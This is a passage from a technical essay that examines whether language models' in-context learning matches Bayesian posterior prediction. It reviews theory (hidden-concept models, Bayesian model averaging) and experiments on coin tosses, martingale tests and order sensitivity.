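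### The objective and its minimum

Pretraining a large language model minimises log loss on the next token. Some of the small models fit this premise less well, because Raventós and colleagues trained their regression networks on squared error, which depends only on the predicted mean.

The second premise is a mathematical fact, but it is less informative about text than about coins. With coins, the latent variable is the bias, because the researcher generated the data from biases. For text, we can choose the latent variable ourselves, and could even choose the whole document. The posterior would then cover every document that begins with the text so far, and averaging their next tokens would give the best forecast. That is a valid posterior predictive, but it doesn't explain why examples in a prompt help. To explain that, we need a latent variable that ordinary documents and prompts have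 in common.

### A model of text with hidden concepts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed such a variable in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their model of text, each document has a hidden *concept* $\theta$, drawn from a prior, that sets the transition probabilities of the hidden Markov model generating the tokens. A concept might, for example, capture how Wikipedia biographies tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict a document well, a language model has to infer its concept from the earlier sentences.

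A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" consists of separate examples that share one concept, $\theta^*$. If the model has learned the distribution of documents exactly, its forecast is

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\, p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta.$$

The prompt is unlike a typical document. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every transition between examples is improbable under the true concept and might favour a wrong one.

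Xie and colleagues therefore make several assumptions about the joins between examples. A special delimiter token separates the examples, and no wrong concept makes delimiters much more likely than the true concept does. New examples start roughly as text after a delimiter would. They also assume that the true concept belongs to the family of concepts in the training data and gives every transition between hidden states a positive probability, so no prompt is impossible.

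After $n$ examples, the likelihood of a rival concept relative to the true one is $\exp(n\,r_n(\theta))$, where

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}.$$

If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, the rival's weight falls exponentially. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens whenever

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

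The left side is the average evidence against the rival from the $k$ tokens of one example, and the right side is an upper bound on the misleading evidence from one join. Suppose an example provides 1.5 nats of evidence and a join subtracts 1 nat. Ten examples then favour the true concept by 5 nats, or about 148 to one. If each join actually subtracted 2 nats, the same ten examples would favour the rival by about 148 to one, and further examples would increase those odds.

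When the condition holds for every rival, the answer the model ranks highest becomes the one that is actually most probable as the number of examples grows. If some rivals are too similar to rule out, the extra error still shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$, because similar concepts give similar answers. Both results concern only which answer the model ranks highest, so a model could satisfy the theorem while giving that answer a probability of 0.51 when the correct figure is 0.99.

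Xie and colleagues also tested the idea on GINC, an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens generated from a mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs on it, then prompted them with up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory implies. Transformers trained on only one concept did not improve with more examples. Training on random transitions also failed to produce in-context learning, even though it exposed the network to every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. In-context learning therefore required the mixture of concepts. It also failed on prompts from concepts outside the original five.

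The main results are accuracies, which don't measure how close the networks' predictions came to the exact posterior predictive. On that question, the experiment is weaker evidence than the later ones with coins and Markov chains.

### Does training get close enough?

Xie and colleagues assume in their proof that the model fits its training distribution exactly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, make the same assumption but allow a much more general process than a hidden Markov model. Their prompts contain inputs and responses, and a hidden concept governs how the responses depend on the inputs. A perfectly pretrained model's forecast is again the posterior predictive, here an average over concepts, which they call *Bayesian model averaging*. The result holds for any architecture because it follows from the rules of probability applied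 to the data. Whether it describes a real network depends entirely on how closely the network fits its training distribution.

The result does imply that the average loss over $t$ examples exceeds that of a predictor that knows the concept by at most $\log(1/P(z^*))/t$, where $P(z^*)$ is the concept's prior probability. If that probability is one in a million, the extra loss is at most 20 bits in total, or one bit per example in a prompt of 20.

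Zhang and colleagues also connect the average to attention. For a linear task with a Gaussian prior, the best forecast is a weighted sum of earlier responses, with weights that depend on how similar the inputs are. They prove that standard attention approaches a multiple of this formula as the number of examples grows, assuming, among other things, that the examples are independent. So attention is well suited to this kind of averaging, but a trained attention layer could do something else.

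They then drop the assumption of perfect pretraining and bound the average total variation distance between a trained transformer's forecasts and the ideal ones. One part of the bound reflects what the network can represent. It shrinks exponentially in the fourth root of the depth, so doubling the exponent takes sixteen times as many layers. Another part reflects limited training data and is far too big to be useful for large models. For a network with GPT-3's dimensions and ten trillion training tokens, a rough calculation that ignores an unspecified constant puts this part above two million, although total variation can never exceed one. The real error may be small, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

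Small models give mixed evidence. Many come within 0.01 bits of the optimum, but above the task-diversity threshold they learn a predictor with a higher training loss than the memorising predictor.

A weaker version of the premise has better support in large models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, assume only that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy to learn. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but answers only 60% correctly. Lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, so if that adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it. The model should then be *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

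Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They sampled many answers to each question and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

Calibration is much weaker than Bayes-optimality, though. If a coin's bias is drawn from a uniform prior, a forecaster who learns nothing from earlier tosses and always gives heads a probability of 1/2 is still perfectly calibrated, since half of all tosses come up heads on average.

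### Prompts that are unlike the training data

A model with a very small average error could still make large errors on prompts. If prompts in a certain format make up one millionth of the training text, a model whose average total variation error is also one millionth could be completely wrong on every one of them.

Zhang and colleagues handle this by assuming that no prompt is more than $\kappa$ times as probable in the test as in the training data. Their bound on the loss multiplies the pretraining error by $\kappa$, which is at least a million in the example. If the test includes a kind of prompt that never occurs in the training data, no finite $\kappa$ exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

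The GINC results show that one network can predict documents better than another and still be worse at learning from examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the best transformer had a loss of 1.33 on new documents and an accuracy of 84.7% on prompts. An LSTM had a slightly higher loss, 1.35, but an accuracy of 95.8%. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well here because they resemble hidden Markov models.

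They also found settings in which a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, and accuracy recovered only as they added more. They attribute the initial drop to the prompt's unfamiliar structure. GPT-3 also does worse with a few examples than with none on some benchmarks, but the cause may be different.

It is hard to judge how far a prompt is from a language model's training data. Lists of translated words are common online, and long strings of coin tosses are less so. The premise that prompts resemble the training data is therefore least secure in tests with artificial data, although these are also the tests for which researchers can calculate the Bayes-optimal prediction.

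### What later training does to the forecast

Companies usually train a language model further before releasing it. *Instruction tuning* trains it on examples of good responses. This still minimises log loss, but on different data, which changes the implicit prior. Reinforcement learning replaces the objective with a reward $r$, often with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* derives the best possible result of such training:

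$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y\mid x)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier model, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If training gives a reward of 1 for correctly guessing the next toss of the coin with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the expected reward is 6/34 for guessing one and 28/34 for guessing zero. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a forecast of 0.18 from the earlier model, the new model guesses one with a probability of about 0.0003. It guesses correctly more often than the earlier model, but its output probability is no longer a forecast of the next toss.

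The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the earlier model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. But a reward is not evidence about which token comes next, so the resemblance is no reason to expect a posterior predictive for text. Practical algorithms also only approximate the formula.

Experiments on language models suggest the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to benchmarks that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a confident guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

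Instruction tuning's effect on learning from examples matters more here. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spectrum Tuning*, using tasks that require a model to adapt to new information, such as predicting one person's survey answers from their earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Log loss worsened much more. On one survey task, the accuracy of Google's gemma-3-12b fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. On general capability benchmarks, tuning rarely lowered accuracy. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create strong priors that a few examples can't override. If so, a tuned model might still update correctly, but from a prior poorly suited to these tasks.

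Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested OLMo-2 at successive stages of its training. They asked it to choose options at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and measured the total variation distance between its choices and the target. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after training on human preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Further pretraining of another model, Qwen2.5, on non-instruction data did not cause a similar increase, so the cause is probably the kind of training rather than the amount. The base models were also inaccurate. This evidence is indirect because choosing at random when instructed is a different task from forecasting data.

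When a model reasons before answering, its answer may also no longer reflect its pretrained forecast. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models were no longer reliably calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first. Their explanation is that a model can't easily adjust its confidence in an answer it hasn't worked out yet.

So the argument applies at best to base models that answer directly, which is not how most people use language models.

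### Three views of the evidence

**The match follows from the training objective.** On this view, small models match the optimum because log loss rewards it, and large models are trained with the same loss. Bayesian model averaging doesn't depend on the architecture, and both transformers and recurrent networks have come close to the optimum on some tasks. The main uncertainty was whether ordinary training would find such a solution, and it has done so on coins, regression, Markov chains and even hidden codes that no network could enumerate. The calibration of base models suggests that log loss has the same effect in large models.

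This is a good reason to expect approximately Bayesian forecasts on patterns that are common in text. It is a much weaker reason to expect them on rare patterns, where errors add almost nothing to the training loss.

**Small models are useful for studying large ones but prove nothing about them.** Xie and colleagues argue that a small network and dataset are relatively large when the training distribution is simple, and that small experiments let researchers control properties such as which concepts appear in training. GINC reproduced several effects seen in GPT-3. For example, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Such experiments can show that a transformer is able to make Bayesian forecasts, and they suggest what to look for in a large model. But similar behaviour in small and large models can have different causes. Zhao says of deep learning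 theory in general that each approach reveals a real mechanism but imposes its own assumptions.

I find this view the most convincing of the three, because in a small experiment we assume the premises that are most doubtful for a large model. It should also apply to failures, since we could infer little even about eight-layer transformers from the two-layer ones that missed the hidden code.

**Natural text has no single latent task.** A document can change topic, quote another author or switch from prose to code, whereas a coin's bias stays the same throughout. Sorensen and colleagues point out that their own tasks assume that order is irrelevant and that the generating process stays the same, and that neither assumption holds for pretraining text. Text can also be divided into tasks in more than one way. One analyst might divide it by topic and another by author, and they would then disagree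 about the correct posterior.

However, if both descriptions imply the same distribution over documents, they also imply the same probability for the next token, and so the same best forecast. This objection therefore counts against assuming a single posterior over tasks, but not against the idea of an optimal forecast.

The objection is harder to answer when a prompt does not appear in the training corpus. The corpus then contains no frequencies for what follows the prompt, so the optimal prediction depends on which larger population of possible texts we assume the corpus was sampled from. Reasonable people could choose different populations and get different forecasts. "Bayes-optimal relative to the training text" may therefore have no definite meaning for novel prompts, where in-context learning is most interesting.

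Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a language model's internal updating is not Bayesian in general and doesn't need to be. In their view, a separate controller could keep explicit probabilities for what matters to a decision, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests, and treat the model's outputs as evidence.

### Is the claim empty?

By de Finetti's theorem, every exchangeable predictor is Bayesian for some prior. A forecaster who predicts a one with probability 1/2 after any number of tosses has a prior that allows only fair coins. Another forecaster, who adds 100 to each count, has a Beta(100, 100) prior and still predicts a one with probability 0.45 after 5 ones and 27 zeros. If both count as Bayesian, knowing that a model is Bayesian doesn't seem to tell us much about how well it learns.

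Even in this form, the claim still has some content, because a predictor can fail to be exchangeable. Suppose a model predicts a one with probability 0.7 after a one and 0.3 after a zero, whatever came before. It can then assign different probabilities to sequences with the same number of ones and zeros, so no prior over a coin's bias can reproduce its forecasts. Falck and colleagues report violations of this general kind in language models, which the next section describes. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) uses de Finetti's theorem to give a generative model an implicit prior, but calls this "a convenient abuse of notation" when the model is only approximately exchangeable.

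A better reply is to fix the prior before looking at the forecasts, as Feder and Urbanke do, and as Aswadi and colleagues do. This commits the researcher to a specific forecast after every history, so the claim can turn out to be false. For example, above the task-diversity threshold, the prior that contains only the training tasks fails to match the model's forecasts.

Nobody can determine a language model's prior from its training text, but a researcher can estimate a prior from some prompts and test it on others. In the first section, a Beta(12, 12) prior explained a forecast of 0.30 after 5 ones and 27 zeros. The same prior implies a forecast of 0.18 after 50 ones and 270 zeros, so if the model still forecasts 0.30 there, that prior is wrong. A prior split evenly between biases of 0.3 and 0.7 would fit both answers, but it also implies a forecast of 0.58 after a single one, which can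 also be tested. Each new prompt leaves fewer priors that fit. If the only ones left are contrived, calling the model Bayesian explains very little.

It also helps to compare a model's forecasts with non-Bayesian rules, if the rules are chosen carefully. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) compares forecasts with both a Bayesian reference and simple rules based on observed frequencies, including Laplace's. For a coin, however, Laplace's add-one rule is the posterior predictive under a uniform prior, so it can't serve as a non-Bayesian alternative.

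### What a failed match would show

When a small model fails to match the reference, the cause is usually limited capacity or training that has not found the optimum. When a large model fails, one of the other premises could also be false, or the reference could have the wrong prior. Some of these causes are easy to check. If the base model matches the reference but the tuned version doesn't, later training is responsible. If the match improves when the same data appear in a more familiar format, the prompt was too unlike the training text. If no plausible prior fits the model's forecasts across many prompts, the model is probably not updating by Bayes' rule.

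Sensitivity to order is a special case because averaging forecasts over different orders can remove the error. Suppose a model forecasts 0.10 for one ordering of the 32 tosses and 0.26 for another. Averaged over the two orderings, its expected loss on the next toss is about 0.034 bits above the optimum, but the mean of the two forecasts, 0.18, is almost exactly right. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* splits a model's excess loss into the part that averaging over orders removes and the part that remains. If averaging removes nearly all of it, the model uses the evidence correctly overall, but its individual forecasts vary with the order.

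Strings of coin tosses are too rare in the training data to affect a model's loss much, so a model could fail on them and still predict ordinary text well.

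## Testing a language model's next-token predictions on artificial data

Researchers can give a pretrained language model the same coin tosses that they use with small models. They write a series of tosses into a prompt and read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next result. They then compare these with the posterior predictive probabilities under a chosen prior, and repeat this for many sequences. They usually don't train the model on the source of the tosses beforehand.

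### From token probabilities to a forecast

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on heads, then on tails, then on". A model assigns probability to every token in its vocabulary, so some of the probability goes to words other than "heads" and "tails". Some models also split "tails" into two tokens, so its probability is the product of the two token probabilities.

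Gupta and colleagues divided each outcome's probability by the sum of the two outcomes' probabilities. If "heads" has probability 0.03 and "tails" has 0.01, the forecast for heads is 0.75. Liu and colleagues, who tested language models on dynamical systems in 2024, exponentiated the probabilities before dividing, which gives 0.505 for the same numbers. A model that assigns heads three times the probability of tails would then appear to forecast a nearly fair coin.

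Dividing also hides how much probability the model gave to other tokens, so Chlon, Khamis and colleagues report that amount too in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025, revised 2026). After four binary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave the symbols 0 and 1 only 91% of its probability on average. The missing 9% adds at least 0.14 bits of error, while the error in the rescaled forecast, averaged over orderings of the symbols, was only 0.011 bits. It is hard to count this as a fault in the model, because it has to infer that only zeros and ones will follow, while the reference predictor has that built in.

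The form of the question also matters. When Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a bare list of number pairs generated by a noisy linear rule, its forecasts for the next digit were similar to those of Bayesian regression. When they asked instead whether the next value would exceed a threshold, its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" did not match those of Bayesian regression.

Tokenisation can make a task harder. A coin toss takes one token, but a number such as 1.1 usually takes several, and the model has to learn how they depend on each other. For this reason, *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* treats each example as a string of tokens whose order matters, even though the order of the examples may not. The choice of symbols seems to matter less for coin tosses. Falck and colleagues replaced the digits 1 and 0 with words such as "tiger" and "hedgehog" and saw no important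 difference.

### A preference for heads

Gupta and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to heads before seeing any tosses, using 50 different wordings of a prompt for a single toss. Every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. They then stated the coin's bias in the prompt, for example that it lands on heads 20% of the time. Base models still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, mostly regardless of the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models' predictions were somewhat closer to the stated bias, especially when it was 0% or 100%. In a family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

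Example tosses in the prompt improved the forecasts more than descriptions did. As few as three tosses helped significantly, but even 100 did not remove the error completely. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires and that most of the error comes from poor priors.

Their own measurements fit this conclusion badly. They generated 50 tosses of a coin with bias 0.75 followed by 50 with bias 0.25, and fitted each model's forecasts with a rule that can give older tosses less weight. The rule keeps counts $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails, and forecasts heads with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. At each toss it multiplies both counts by a discount $\gamma$, then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. With $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With a smaller $\gamma$, the total weight of past tosses levels off at $1/(1-\gamma)$,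 which is effectively the length of the model's memory.

| Model | Best-fitting $\gamma$ | Effective memory (tosses) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.911 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.881 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.878 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.690 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.491 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.466 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.327 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.309 | 1.4 |

This discount changes the forecasts a great deal, though Gupta and colleagues call it slight. After 32 tosses with 5 ones and 27 zeros, with both counts starting at 1, ordinary updating gives a probability of 0.18 that the next toss is a one, whatever the order of the tosses. With Llama-3.1-8B's discount, the probability is 0.48 if the five ones came last and 0.02 if they came first.

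The models' forgetting could still be Bayesian, because the coin did change halfway through, and a Bayesian who thought that coins sometimes change would also give more weight to recent tosses. The fit doesn't show whether the models forget this quickly when the coin stays the same. The instruction-tuned model has the shorter memory in two of the three pairs tested and the longer memory in the Mistral pair, although Gupta and colleagues say that instruction-tuned models generally have shorter memories.

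They also found almost no correlation between how much attention the model gives a group of tosses and the quality of its forecast. This is only weak evidence against an attention-based account of Bayesian averaging, because the amount of attention does not show what information it carries.

### The martingale property

So far, each comparison has depended on a chosen prior. Falck and colleagues looked for a property that every Bayesian forecaster of exchangeable data must have, whatever its prior. Write $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ for the tosses. A model has the *martingale property* if, after every history $Z_{1:n}$ and for every $k \geq 1$,

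$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}).$$

The left side is the forecast for the next toss, and the right side is the forecast for a later toss, made without seeing the tosses in between. To compute the right side for a language model, a researcher has the model generate the tosses in between, records its forecast for the later toss, and averages the forecasts over many repetitions.

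For example, after 5 ones and 27 zeros, the add-one rule's forecast moves from 6/34 to 7/35 or 6/35, depending on the toss it generates. The average is

$$\tfrac{6}{34}\cdot\tfrac{7}{35} + \tfrac{28}{34}\cdot\tfrac{6}{35} = \tfrac{6}{34},$$

so the forecast has not changed on average.

Now suppose a model predicts a one with probability 0.18, raises this to 0.30 after generating a one, and lowers it only to 0.17 after generating a zero. Its average forecast after that step is $0.18 \times 0.30 + 0.82 \times 0.17 = 0.193$, so the probability of a one has risen on average without any new data. If this happens at every step, the model's continuations will contain more and more ones.

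Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, but some predictors that are not exchangeable have it too. The forgetting rule is one of them. Write $s = \alpha + \beta$ and $f = \alpha/s$. After one generated toss, its average forecast is

$$\frac{\gamma\alpha + f}{\gamma s + 1} = \frac{f(\gamma s + 1)}{\gamma s + 1} = f.$$

A model whose forecasts depend heavily on the order of the data, as Gupta and colleagues describe, could therefore still pass every test of the martingale property.

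The forgetting rule does differ from a Bayesian forecaster in how much its continuations vary. With $\gamma = 0.88$, the latest toss always has at least 12% of the total weight, so the forecast never settles at an intermediate value, and every continuation eventually produces only ones or only zeros.

### Three statistics on six models

Falck and colleagues tested six models released between 2020 and 2023: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used three artificial datasets:

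- coin tosses with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1, 0 or 1 and variance 1
- records of imaginary patients, where 30% of those without a fever and 70% of those with one had a disease

In each prompt, Falck and colleagues described the source and specified that the data were independent and identically distributed. The model then continued the data, usually 200 times per setting. GPT-4's chat interface marks which text the model wrote, which could have let the model distinguish its own data from the observed data. Falck and colleagues therefore requested one item at a time and added each to the user's part of the prompt.

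They computed three statistics from $J$ continuations of length $m$. The first, $T_1$, is the average of the first half of each continuation minus the average of the second half. It should be close to zero if the forecasts don't drift. For the normal data, they also computed $T_1$ on the squares of the numbers to detect changes in their spread.

The second statistic looks for dependence between neighbours:

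$$T_{2,k} = \frac{1}{Jm}\sum_{j}\sum_i \big(z^{(j)}_{i+1} - z^{(j)}_{i+k}\big)\,z^{(j)}_i.$$

For a coin, this compares how often two neighbouring tosses are both ones with how often two tosses further apart are both ones. A model that produces too many streaks would give a positive value. The third statistic, $T_3$, measures how uncertain the model is about the coin's bias, using the interquartile range of the bias estimates from different continuations.

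Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure on a Bayesian reference predictor to get the range of acceptable values for $T_1$ and $T_2$. The choice of the predictor's prior made little difference. With 50 observed tosses, replacing a uniform prior with Beta(1, 11) moved the limits of the range by about 0.0001.

Given 50 observed coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common with 100 generated tosses. Falck and colleagues also had Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B generate 1,000 tosses from 100 observed tosses, and the proportion of ones rose steadily.

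Part of the contrast between short and long continuations arises because the test can detect smaller differences in long ones. By a rough calculation, with 200 continuations of 25 tosses, the test cannot reliably detect a difference between the halves of less than about 0.03. With continuations of 100 tosses, it can detect a difference about half that size. So some of the models that passed may have been drifting slightly from the start.

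On normally distributed data with a true mean of −1 and 100 observed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Results were similar for a mean of 1, so minus signs don't explain the failures. With a mean of 0, the models often passed on short continuations. GPT-3.5's numbers did not drift when the mean was −1, but their variance was 0.71. The prompt gave the variance as 1, and uncertainty about the mean can only add to that, so no Bayesian predictor using the stated distribution could produce such a low value.

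Falck and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the patient-record task, and both deviated from the reference after 80 observed patients and 40 generated ones.

A Bayesian forecaster's uncertainty, measured by the interquartile range, should roughly halve with four times as much data. The range shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to the expected rate. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few tosses. A prior concentrated near the true bias of one half could explain the overconfidence, but such a prior would also keep the range small with more data, whereas GPT-3.5's range became larger than the reference's. A fixed-length memory could explain the slow shrinking, since the model's uncertainty would stop falling once the memory was full.

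### Whether a failed test rules out Bayesian prediction

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They go too far when they also say that a model that fails is not following "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning".

Given the first 32 coin tosses, a language model's forecast for the fortieth is an average over the possible outcomes of the tosses in between. By the law of total probability, that forecast stays the same in expectation as the model generates those tosses, and this holds for any model that generates one item at a time. A failed martingale test therefore means that, given the same 32 tosses, the model's forecasts for the thirty-third and fortieth tosses differ. This shows that the model is not treating them as tosses of the same coin, but it could still be conditioning correctly on some other process.

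The two-state hidden Markov model from the third section, whose hidden state changes only occasionally, is such a process. After a single A, the Bayes-optimal probability of another A is 0.64 at the next step, 0.62 at the step after that, and close to 0.50 far ahead. A predictor that gives these probabilities fails the martingale test even though it is exactly Bayesian.

A model that treats a list of tosses as ordinary text could fail in the same way. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes Bayesian models as a benchmark on the grounds that predicting text requires inferences about the events it describes. That argument does not depend on the text being exchangeable.

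Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the training data of language models are typically not exchangeable, and that the hidden-concept model of Xie and colleagues doesn't strictly assume exchangeable examples either. They also suggest that a model's predictions might allow for several kinds of text, and that the model might stop treating the data as coin tosses with some small probability $p$ at each step. The chance that this happens within $m$ steps is $1-(1-p)^m$. With $p = 0.01$, it is 22% after 25 tosses and 63% after 100. Falck and colleagues say they concentrated on shorter continuations because long ones would make the hypothesis they were testing trivially false.

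However, Falck and colleagues' prompts said that the tosses were independent and identically distributed. To defend the models as Bayesian, one has to claim that their predictions did not fully rely on this statement. That is plausible for base models, since those that Gupta and colleagues tested did not use statements about a coin's bias. It is less plausible for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which generally did worst and were the only two models trained to follow instructions. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have caused the problem, because GPT-3.5 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model, which is otherwise similar.

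They also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses with uniformly distributed biases. The model then came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some tests. Unfamiliar data therefore seem to explain some of the failures, though perhaps not all.

These results are good evidence that the models do not forecast a long run of coin tosses the way a Bayesian would if they believed the prompt. They are much weaker evidence about how well the models predict ordinary text.

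### Averaging over orderings

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable, but argue that the important question is how much log loss this costs. Let $b$ be the Bayesian forecast, $q^g$ the model's forecast when the data appear in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of the model's forecasts over all orders. The previous section described how they split the excess loss. The exact identity is

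$$\mathbb{E}_g\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q^g) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J,$$

where $J \geq 0$ is the loss from using one order instead of the average. They also show that a small loss limits how much the forecasts can vary. If the average loss is 0.01 nats, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the forecasts for two random orders is at most 0.14. That is still a large difference for two prompts that contain the same evidence.

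In their main test, Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models up to 256 symbols without any instruction. The reference predictor has a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for binary symbols and the corresponding prior for four possible symbols. To avoid probabilities near zero, they mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into the model's. After 256 binary symbols in a single order, the loss was 0.020 bits above the optimum for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits above it for the 14-billion-parameter model. With four possible symbols, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

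These losses are small, but much larger than those of networks trained on coin tosses. Qwen2.5-7B lost more than ten times as much on one forecast as Feder and Urbanke's two-layer transformer lost in total over 256 forecasts with the two-bias prior. Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts were off by about 4 percentage points on average, while a Bayesian's remaining uncertainty about the coin's bias after 256 tosses has a standard deviation of at most about 3 points.

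Averaging over orderings gives much smaller figures for binary symbols, 0.0022 and 0.0010 bits. Chlon and colleagues calculated these with the reversed divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,b)$, whereas log loss depends on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q)$, so they are not directly comparable with the other figures. The two divergences are similar when the forecasts are close, but the reversed one can understate how much overconfidence adds to log loss. If the right forecast is 0.10 and the model gives 0.02, the model's expected log loss is 0.122 bits higher than the right forecast's, but the reversed divergence is only 0.074 bits. With an alphabet of four, the reversed divergence between the averaged forecasts and the reference was still 0.12 to 0.13 bits after just four symbols.

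Averaging over orders can also make a poor forecaster look good. For example, on sequences with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the forgetting rule with a memory of about eight tosses forecasts anything from 0.02 to 0.48, depending on the order. Its average forecast over all orders is 0.158, which is only 0.002 bits worse than the uniform-prior optimum of 6/34. A nearly optimal average therefore does not show that the model uses all the evidence in any one prompt, and an ordinary user's prompt presents the evidence in only one order.

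Chlon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 with a non-Bayesian rule, the raw frequency. After four binary symbols, the model's averaged forecasts were 0.13 to 0.15 bits closer to the Bayesian reference than to the raw frequency. But this was an easy test, because in about half of those cases the raw frequency gave one of the symbols a probability of zero before they mixed in the uniform forecast. The forgetting rule would have been a harder test.

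The average also addresses only part of Falck and colleagues' objection. In their martingale tests, they shuffled the observed data before generating each continuation, so the drift they found did not result from one unlucky ordering of the tosses.

### Where the order effects come from

Transformers usually receive the order of their input through a *position encoding*, which marks each token with its place in the sequence. Chlon and colleagues changed these marks in Qwen2.5-7B without changing its weights or the text. When they restarted the numbering at each example, the variance of the model's forecasts across orderings fell by a factor of 21, but its log loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. So the position marks account for most of the order effect, but reducing it in this way did not improve the forecasts. In a control task where the first example was special, the same change raised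 the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers on coin tosses with different position encodings. Without an encoding, the order of the tosses made no difference, and could not have, because the network pooled its inputs in a way that ignores order. With an encoding, the variance across orderings was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. They conclude that failures of exchangeability come from the encoding.

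For Qwen2.5-7B, the variance was about $5 \times 10^{-3}$, thousands of times larger than for the small transformers with a position encoding. The tests differed in other ways, but a position encoding alone evidently need not make a model very sensitive to order when its training data are exchangeable. Qwen2.5-7B's larger variance more likely comes from training on text, where order usually matters.

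Chlon and colleagues also looked for the counts of ones and zeros inside Qwen2.5-7B. They found a small set of directions in its activations that differed between prompts with different counts, and copied the activations along those directions from one prompt to another. This moved the second prompt's forecast 85% to 88% of the way to the first prompt's, while copying along random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore uses information about the counts, although its forecasts also depend on order.

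### Regression, hidden Markov models and later tests

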